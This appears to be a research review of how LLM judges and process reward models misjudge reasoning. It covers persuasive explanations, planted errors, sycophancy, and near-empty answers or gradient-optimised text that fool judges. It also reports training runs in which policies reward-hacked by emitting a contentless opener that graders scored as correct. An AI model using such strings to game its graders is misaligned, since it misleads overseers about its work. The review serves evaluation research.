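Relevant reasoning sways judges much more. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges assess answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing out any reasoning of its own. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted wrong answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The percentages are calculated from the published rates.

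| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B, which represents the weaker judges here, accepted many more wrong answers when it could see the reasoning. The stronger judges did not when shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and two of them used it to catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became too strict, rejecting 44% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers after seeing the reasoning, up from 9% before.

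DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all the judges, including the strong ones. GPT-4o accepted five times as many wrong answers when given this reasoning as it did without it. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. That would match the earlier case, in which a verifier caught fewer errors as the model writing the solutions got stronger.

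Reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B first placed the song on the wrong album. It then gave a consistent account of how the wrong woman came to be in the video, and weak judges accepted the answer. A judge that lacks the correct fact has little besides the account itself on which to base its verdict.

In mathematics the judge can, in principle, check the steps. One test used 140 of Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems, half of them wrong. GPT-4o accepted one of the 70 wrong answers when it saw only the answer and six when it also saw the reasoning. With the reasoning visible, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 38 wrong answers instead of 49, while Qwen3-8B accepted 59 instead of 37. Seeing the reasoning therefore affected the two strong judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning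 did on factual questions. The sample is small, though, and the judges might have done better if they could have worked through the problems first.

Tu and colleagues tested whether coherence itself mattered by inserting four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of the factual answers, down from 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1%, down from 24%. Putting the same facts at the end had a weaker effect on GPT-4o, which accepted 39%. The facts had no bearing on whether the answers were right, so the judges were reacting at least partly to how coherent the text was.

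### Ordinary explanations against persuasive ones

Plain explanations can mislead judges about as much as persuasive ones. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. They kept the answers the same and varied the explanations attached to them. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation and 29.9% with a deliberately persuasive one.

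The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques. Three language models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how strongly each technique relied on rhetoric. The ratings did not correlate with how much each technique misled the judges. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and dense information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

An explanation helped an answer only when it supported that particular answer. In two control conditions, generic text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with generic text.

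The explanations also made the judges accept more correct answers, with a plain explanation cutting the share they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. In signal-detection terms, the explanations lowered the judges' threshold for acceptance but did not clearly change d′, a measure of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. At the average rates, an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.33 without an explanation and by 1.24 with a plain one. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so someone looking only at accuracy could easily miss the shift toward acceptance.

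Most of the effect came from the eight open models, whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became stricter. However, explanations did mislead GPT-5.6 Luna on a second dataset.

Knowing the right answer did not fully protect the judges from persuasive explanations. The team also paired wrong answers with 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. Persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which the judges rejected these wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The effect on ratings also grew when the team merged the answer and the explanation into a single response, which is how solutions to math problems usually appear.

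An agent's stated reasoning also sways the models that judge its work, according to *Gaming the Judge* (2026).

A step-level verifier always receives the reasoning, so comparing its verdicts with and without an explanation would make little sense. A proof also contains its own evidence, whereas an explanation of a picture can only describe evidence that lies elsewhere. Verifiers often miss unjustified leaps, as the tests on university-level proofs showed, and these are easy to overlook in an argument that otherwise reads well. A verifier that checked every step properly would not need to rely on overall plausibility. Relying too heavily on the coherence of the text would produce these misses, although the experiments on answers do not establish that this is the cause.

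### Is it sycophancy?

Sycophancy is agreeing with what someone asserts or wants instead of with the evidence. It could explain why judges accept wrong solutions, since submitting a solution implies that it is right. But most research on mathematical sycophancy tests models as solvers rather than as judges.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered 504 competition problems so that the task in each was to prove a false but plausible statement. In one problem, the original task was to find all functions f on the very large integers with f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered task was to prove that a nonzero function of this kind exists, when none does. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but still produced a supposed proof of the false statement 29% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

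Deference to the user is probably only part of the reason. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version for 21.5% of the problems it could solve in their original form and 47.7% of those it could not. A model that cannot solve the original problem may fail to detect that the altered statement is false. The benchmark counts this as sycophancy, but a model that does not defer to users could make the same mistake.

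*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which models received both true statements and altered, false ones, with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to disprove a statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 81.3% of the true statements correctly but only 60.7% of the false ones, and the other two models tested also did worse on the false ones. The models were therefore still biased towards accepting a plausible theorem when the user had not insisted that it was true.

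In another version of the test, models could criticise and revise their proofs. They failed mainly by trying to repair a flawed proof instead of rejecting the statement. This version also tested solvers rather than verifiers, but the same tendency could help explain why verifiers miss gaps.

Pressure from a user can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models questions and then challenged their answers for eight rounds without new evidence. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer, its written reasoning still reached the correct answer about half the time. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" and the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then answered D.

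The proportion was 32% on grade-school mathematics, and fell to 13–15% on the multiple-choice sets when the team switched off the model's reasoning. Overall, the model still changed its answer less often with reasoning than without. The experiment tested models defending their own answers. A generative verifier could fail in the same way by writing an accurate critique and then giving the opposite verdict, but the study does not show how often that happens.

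Sycophancy explains the results on judges less well. If judges mainly deferred to the author, stronger appeals should have worked better than plain explanations, and expressions of confidence should have raised acceptance. Neither happened, and GPT-4o lowered its scores when told that most people agreed. A simpler explanation is that judges give coherent arguments too much weight as evidence. Deference may still explain some of the smaller effects, such as the rise in scores after appeals to the judge's past verdicts.

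### Too much scepticism

Some models make the opposite mistake and reject valid reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models in a role close to a verifier's by asking them whether causal claims followed from short descriptions. In the simplest set, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones, even though it had not been told to be sceptical. GPT-4-Turbo classified every claim in that set correctly.

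In a harder set, Chang challenged the models' verdicts with messages such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink". Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct verdicts, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct verdicts and corrected 65% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell slightly, from 87.8% to 84.5%, because it had started with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Across models, many of the reversals turned a correct rejection into an acceptance. Asking a verifier to reconsider can therefore make it accept flawed reasoning.

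Most of the models' verdicts hardly changed when the user simply argued for the flawed claim. This is further evidence that the author's insistence is not the main danger. A general expression of doubt did more harm, perhaps because it gave the model no specific point to examine.

Chang also warns that an overly sceptical prompt can make a model reject too much, but did not measure this separately. Cai and colleagues gave ten judges a milder instruction, to decide conservatively. On average, the judges then rejected 25% more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations, and still accepted more correct answers than they had without explanations. The effect varied widely between judges. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point.

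*Euston* (2026) tests mathematical sycophancy with 200 true statements and 200 false ones, so that a model that rejects everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

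## Which deliberately planted errors do verifiers miss?

Verifiers usually catch a planted error that contradicts the question or an earlier step. They more often miss one that leaves out, for example, a condition, a justification or a whole step. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who altered correct solutions in known places. Because they know exactly what changed, they can compare kinds of error more easily than with mistakes models make on their own.

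### Three errors in one problem

Suppose the task is to find every solution of x² = 3x + 4x. The equation simplifies to x² = 7x, so the answers are 0 and 7.

Suppose the correct equation for a problem is x² = 3x + 4x. A solution with an arithmetic slip might add 3x and 4x to get 8x, and answer 0 and 8. A solution with an unstated assumption might divide both sides of x² = 7x by x and answer only 7, losing the answer 0 because dividing by x is valid only if x is not 0. A solution with a wrong plan might start from a different equation, x² = 3x + 4, factor it correctly as (x − 4)(x + 1) = 0, and answer 4 and −1.

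| Check | Arithmetic slip | Unstated assumption | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo each calculation | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Test whether each step keeps the same solutions | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Compare the first equation with the question | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Put the answers back into the question | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Compare with the known answer | Caught | Caught | Caught |

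Comparing a solution with the known answer works best here, but it does not locate the error. When there is no known answer, a verifier has to check both the steps and their connection to the question. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes automatic checks that take little compute and run while a model is still writing, but acknowledges that they cannot establish that a solution addresses the right problem, follows a sound strategy or starts from valid premises.

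Wrong plans are common, at least in weak models. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and small model, solve grade-school problems from GSM8K and tested its equations with an algebra program. Every equation was true in 67.1% of the failed solutions, but not all of these had a wrong plan. Hegde classed 23.8% of all failures as wrong plans and 23.7% as misread questions, while others left out a needed quantity or broke off early.

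In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. The right answer is $18, but all four of the model's equations are true.

Hegde's detector passed this solution. It checked signs such as whether the equations held and whether the solution used the numbers in the question. On the test questions, it flagged 12% of wrong-plan solutions but 18.3% of correct ones, so it did worse than chance at detecting wrong plans. A language model that read the question would probably notice that multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense. The result therefore shows only the limits of checking equations.

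Another of Hegde's tests did better on these errors. It changed one number in the question, reran the solution's calculation with the new number, and compared the result with the model's answer to the changed question. The two answers differed for 81.4% of the wrong-plan and misread-question failures that the method could test. But they also differed for 45.5% of correct solutions, largely because the model often got the changed question wrong.

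### Edits to the wording and edits to the meaning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how PRMs react to both kinds of edit. They built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o alter *ProcessBench* examples in eight ways. Four edits kept the meaning: rephrasing, lengthening, shortening and reordering within a step. The other four changed the numbers in the question, swapped in an unrelated question, removed the question, or added an invented assumption to the solution. An automatic check screened the edits, and the team inspected by hand any that moved a score by more than 0.5.

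The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Lengthened | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shortened | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Invented assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

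The table omits swapped questions because the paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about them. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch and Qwen mostly missed it, but the averages in the appendix show a larger drop for Qwen than for Skywork.

Rewording alone changed the score by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions, so these PRMs do not seem to have the bias toward longer answers that researchers have found in other reward models.

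The invented assumptions are harder to interpret. In the paper's example, the words "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" are added to a solution about remainders on division by 20. Nothing in the question supports this assumption, and a strict marker would object that the solution now covers only some cases. But nothing in the added sentence shows how the assumption affects the calculation, and if the later steps ignore it, the final answer is as likely to be right as before.

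Differences in what the two PRMs predict and how their step scores were used may explain much of the gap between them. Qwen's model is meant to find the first error, and the evaluation used its lowest step score. Skywork's model estimates the chance of eventual success, and the evaluation used its last step score. An assumption that the rest of the solution never uses barely affects that chance, so Skywork's small drop may be reasonable for what it predicts.

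Many of Qwen's scores fell by the full point, but a substantial number stayed almost the same, which its average drop of 0.78 obscures. If those were the only two outcomes, that average would mean about 22% of the altered solutions kept their scores.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but Qwen's scores count against the strongest version of this claim. When they changed only the numbers in the question, the solution was just as fluent as before, yet the average score Qwen gave fell by 0.85. A PRM that responded only to fluency would have given the same score, so Qwen's scores must depend in some way on how the solution relates to the question.

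An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack* reported only these edits and concluded that PRMs can overlook logical errors when the text stays fluent. This milder conclusion fits the results of the edits better than the stronger claim, which also draws on later, much harder tests with optimised text and with training.

Checking an argument takes much more than noticing that two numbers differ. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made similar edits in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* and found a similar pattern. Changing the numbers in the question generally affected the scores more than pairing the solution with a different question did, and removing the question affected them least.

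They also tested whether a PRM needs the question to choose among solutions. A 7-billion-parameter language model for math averaged 64.4% on four test sets without any selection. When the smaller Skywork PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, picked the best of 16 attempts, the average rose to 66.5%. When the question was hidden from the PRM, the average was 66.1%, so about four-fifths of the gain remained. Removing the first half of each solution's steps lowered the average more, to 65.5%.

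Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models judge coherence more than they understand the problem. A less damning explanation is that solutions usually repeat the relevant facts, so the PRM can infer most of the question from them. Both explanations suggest that a PRM relying on a solution's own account of the question may miss a wrong plan that follows consistently from a misreading. However, the gains are small, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be partly noise.

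### False statements and missing conditions

*PRMBench*, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), is the largest comparison of planted error types. They took fully correct solutions from the human-labelled dataset PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular flaws. Volunteers checked a tenth of the examples and judged over 92% of those changes correct and reasonable. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and eight types of flaw. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer.

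Song and colleagues scored each verifier out of 100, using a measure designed to limit the advantage of accepting or rejecting too readily. The table compares the average of 14 open PRMs, the best of those PRMs and human evaluators.

| Planted flaw | Average PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement made with high confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Other false statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
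| Subtly altered statement that looks correct | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Rule that does not apply here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Missing condition or premise | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Unnecessary step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |

The PRMs found confident falsehoods more easily than any other flaw. The best PRM scored within 8 points of humans on them but 21 points below humans on missing conditions. The confident and less confident errors were in different examples, so the comparison does not show that confidence helps a verifier notice an error. It does suggest that confident wording does little to stop a verifier from noticing a false statement, which agrees with the earlier evidence on LLM judges.

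The low-scoring error types at the bottom of the table are not equally serious. An unnecessary step can be true, so a verifier that accepts it has not necessarily accepted an error, although filler can raise a solution's average score. Circular reasoning is more serious because an argument that assumes its own conclusion proves nothing. A verifier that checks only whether each statement is true may miss it, because every statement in a circular argument can be true.

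The unstated assumption in the algebra example follows the same pattern. Dividing by x produces the true statement x = 7, so to find the flaw, a verifier has to check what the division requires and detect that the solution never mentioned x = 0.

General-purpose models did little better than PRMs overall. The best of the 25 models, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, compared with 68.2 for the best PRM and 83.8 for humans. These models are all old now, so the ranking of error types is probably more informative than the scores.

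### Steps that seem to follow

A false step can also pass because it sounds like the natural next one. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this with 450 PRM800K solutions whose steps human labellers had all approved. They used a language model to replace one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but inconsistent version. Three LLM judges then read the solution up to and including the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones.

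GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the inconsistent steps, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, compared with 11.4% for GPT-4.1 and 10.4% for o4-mini. The signal-detection measure from the proof tests, d′, is about 2.2 for both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 2.7 for o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1 was therefore stricter than GPT-4.1 but no better at telling correct steps from inconsistent ones.

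The judges did worse when they had to search a whole solution for the error. They flagged 88–94% of the damaged solutions but also 40–55% of the undamaged ones, so their d′ fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. They named the exact step in only 56–68% of the damaged solutions, and when they were wrong they tended to choose a step that came too early. This is a particular problem for training methods that reward individual steps, because a judge can reject a flawed solution but penalise the wrong step.

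Mittal and Arike found that the false steps o4-mini accepted had about 40% fewer mathematical symbols for their length than those it caught. It caught 93–95% of the steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81% of those that had been moderately rewritten. The judge can compare an explicit equation with earlier steps, but a sentence describing what to do next may be vague enough to seem acceptable.

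When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, its explanation tended to be that the step followed directly. Mittal and Arike suggest that it was judging plausibility instead of checking the logic. The explanations are weak evidence for this, since a verifier that accepts a step will naturally give that explanation, whether or not it checked the logic. The difference in symbols is better evidence, but it comes from a small sample, only about 36 false steps that o4-mini accepted.

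### Steps that are not there

In another experiment, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution. The judges rated how complete the remaining reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were 2.9 from o4-mini, 3.0 from GPT-4.1 and 3.3 from DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with a reference rating of 2.2.

The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, so they are not an independent standard. Some of the deleted steps may also have been easy to reconstruct. But the judges rated the solutions too generously and also ranked them poorly. With 70% of the steps deleted, the correlation between their ratings and the reference was at most 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was 0.15. With only 10% deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the maximum rating about 95% of the time, and its ratings had essentially no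 correlation with the reference.

Newer judges also overlook missing steps at times. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how models check AI agents' work against a list of requirements. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally passed work with a missing step, while GPT-5.4 often treated optional requirements as mandatory. A common error was accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. These failures were not planted and the tasks were not proofs, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to older models or to mathematics.

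### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in much harder material, the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting 48 altered solutions are part of a benchmark called Trojan-Bench. For each one, the team chose a target mark from 0 to 7 and planted errors that would lower the score to that mark under the marking scheme. Of the 71 planted errors, the most common were logical gaps (27), followed by misapplied theorems (18). Only 8 were computational slips.

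The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives mark i and the other gives mark j. Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if each grader kept the same overall spread of marks but assigned them independently. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)², so a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

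The two human experts had a kappa of 0.76. Given a reference solution and the marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, a level that some educational testers consider acceptable for automated marking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, at 0.69, when the team averaged 16 of its marks for each solution. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model exceeded 0.53.

The next table shows how far each model's marks were above or below the experts' marks on average.

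| Grader | With reference and marking scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.6 | −1.4 |

When given the reference and marking scheme, several models gave one to two points too many out of seven. Without them, most of the stronger models became too harsh, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained generous. Agreement with the experts also generally fell.

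Models became more lenient when they could see the right solution. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme encourages small models to award most of the points on each line when the text looks roughly right. The leniency may also arise because the team made each flawed solution by editing the reference, so most of its text closely matches the solution the grader is given. Models might be less lenient with a student's independently written solution that has the same logical gap.

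The marks cover whole solutions, so they do not show which planted errors each model missed. With only six problems, one unusual problem could also change the averages considerably.

How well verifiers detect errors also seems to depend on who plants them. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 produce a larger set of flawed solutions. On 48 of these, based on the same olympiad, the models' kappa was 0.07 higher on average than on the human-made set. If model-planted errors are generally easier to spot, *PRMBench* and *C²-Faith*, which both rely on them, may overstate how well verifiers would detect errors planted by a skilled human.

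## Can text that contains no reasoning raise the score?

Several language-model judges have accepted a single punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase as a correct answer. In a separate experiment, one PRM gave near-perfect scores to flawed solutions after researchers appended text chosen to raise the score. Unlike planted errors, which mislead a verifier through a plausible argument, this text contains no argument.

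### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that revealed the problem. The team was training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with known answers. Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge, setting the reward by comparing each response with the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When the team gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs were the same short phrase, an introduction to reasoning with no reasoning after it, and nearly all the others were similar. The judge rated about 90% of the responses as correct.

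The team then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The questions came from five datasets, three on mathematics and two on many subjects. The team gave general-purpose judges the question, the near-empty answer and the reference answer, and instructed them to output "no" if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often some of them output "yes".

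| Judge | Average false acceptance | Highest for one answer on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The acceptance rates depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers on one of the mixed-subject datasets but 28.2% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). GPT-4o accepted 3.6% on AIME and 21.5% on grade-school problems.

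These judges only had to compare final answers, so the experiment did not test whether they could check steps. But a response that is only a colon cannot match a reference answer, so every acceptance is clearly an error.

### Why would a judge accept them?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judge models sometimes solve the question themselves and output "yes" because their own answer matches the reference, without properly considering the submitted answer. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this.

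Hiding the question, so that the model could not solve it, gave some support to this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation seems incomplete outside mathematics. A step-level verifier could not use this remedy, because it needs the question to detect when a solution answers the wrong problem.

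Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were almost useless. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had good accuracy and fairly low false acceptance rates, but those rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Having the judge reason before its verdict and using the majority verdict from five attempts did not reliably help either. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

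### A repair

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by training judges on similar answers labelled as wrong. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically restated the task. They added these sentences to the original data and checked that none matched the ten test answers.

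On average, the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers, and the 32-billion-parameter one accepted 0.8%. On ordinary answers, the smaller judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as a judge trained without the fragments did.

Much of the improvement probably came from ordinary training. A judge built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained only on the original 160,000 responses averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. This comparison is rough because the untrained model had a different prompt. The fragments had a larger effect on the highest rate, which they reduced from 11.5% to 2.9%.

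The repair also did not work against every such text. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, collected a large pool of short strings that fooled other judges and tried them on the repaired judge. At least one string worked on 2–10% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested their repair only on fixed answers and never used the repaired judge to train a policy.

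### Do newer models still accept them?

The weakness persists in open models newer than those Zhao and colleagues tested. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, at least one of the original ten near-empty answers fooled Qwen3-30B on 79–98% of questions, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.3-70B on 33–99%. These figures are not comparable with the averages in the table, because a question counts if any of the ten answers fooled the model.

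Li and colleagues also searched for new strings among continuations to which each judge assigned high probability. The resulting text was fairly natural, and a policy might plausibly write it. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions.

Filtering suspicious text did little to protect some judges. Removing strings with special symbols, role markers or words related to the verdict lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3-30B only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single ordinary conversational word made the model accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

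All these tests replaced the whole answer with the strings. Adding them to a wrong solution instead gave an average success rate of at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. A visible wrong solution gives the judge errors to find, so the rates for near-empty answers greatly overstate the risk from a stray phrase in a full solution.

There is less evidence about models released in 2026. In the picture-question experiment by Cai and colleagues, generic text made judges slightly stricter, but that text accompanied an answer instead of replacing it. The result therefore does not show how often current frontier models accept near-empty answers.

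### Text optimised against a PRM

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether added text could raise a PRM's score on flawed reasoning. They used the PRM's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the score, to search for text that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They then added the same text to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that weren't used in the search. The next table shows the average scores on the AIME 2025 problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three lengths of added text.

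| PRM | No added text | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The text tripled the smaller Skywork model's score, although it contained no information about the new problems and did not correct their solutions. It consisted mostly of mathematical connecting words and formatting. Small changes to the text did not quickly remove the effect, so the high scores did not depend on one exact sequence.

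The larger Skywork model's score rose by at most 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to exploit in this way, but two models are too few to establish a trend. With only eight test solutions, changes of a few hundredths may be noise, though the smaller model's increase of 0.62 is much less likely to be.

Few people outside the developer's team could run this search on a private verifier, because it requires full access to the model's internals. The search also tests the worst case, so it shows that text without reasoning can get a high score, but not how often a model would write such text while solving problems.

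### Did the minimum protect Qwen?

The Qwen PRM's score fell at the longest setting. Tiwari and colleagues propose that the rule for combining step scores protected it. They used the lowest step score as Qwen's overall score and the last step score as Skywork's, as in their tests of edited solutions.

Under the last-step rule, a solution gets the score of its last step, so an appended step raises the score if it scores higher than the step before it. Under the minimum rule, a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and an appended step can never raise it. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so later text cannot change an earlier low score.

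For this reason, Tiwari and colleagues put the added text between the question and the solution when testing Qwen. There it could affect every step's score, but it had to raise the lowest score without lowering another below it. They think the search failed because raising one step's score lowered others.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the team did not test Qwen with the last-step rule or Skywork with the minimum. The two PRMs also differed in their training and in where the text was inserted. The larger Skywork model resisted most of the attack without using the minimum.

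The search may also have worked badly on Qwen. Even on the solutions used for the search, the average score fell from 0.658 without added text to 0.437 with the longest text. A good search should at least have found text that barely lowered the score, if any existed. Perhaps almost any text inserted before the solution lowered Qwen's score, or perhaps the search missed text that would have worked.

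*Stop Summation* indirectly supports using the minimum step score. It reports that training on the lowest future step score, instead of the sum of future scores, significantly reduced reward hacking. But a policy can increase the sum by collecting many high-scoring steps, a weakness the last-step rule doesn't have, so the result does not explain why the search against Qwen failed.

The Qwen PRM was not robust to text without reasoning. When the team later trained a policy on its scores, the policy converged on a single opening sentence with no mathematics, which the PRM scored 1.0. Taking the minimum step score does not prevent this, because the response's only step is harmless and does not score low.

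### Scores, direct verdicts and written critiques

That sentence exposes a different fault from the one in the judges. A judge is wrong when it marks an opener as matching the reference answer, whereas a PRM trained to find the first error can be right when it finds none in the opener. The mistake is treating a lack of errors as evidence of a solution. More accurate step labels would not fix this, so developers would need a separate check that the response reaches an answer.

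Gupta and Joshi report another difference, between generative verifiers and "discriminative" ones, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning. Their evidence comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which tested 13 kinds of manipulation, including empty symbols and gibberish, on 471 mathematics problems. The most vulnerable generative verifier accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that used one kind of manipulation. Two versions of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted at most 1.1% for any kind in the main comparison. All these verifiers compared answers with a reference, so xVerify is not a PRM.

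Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. Manipulated text can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes before its verdict, and training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

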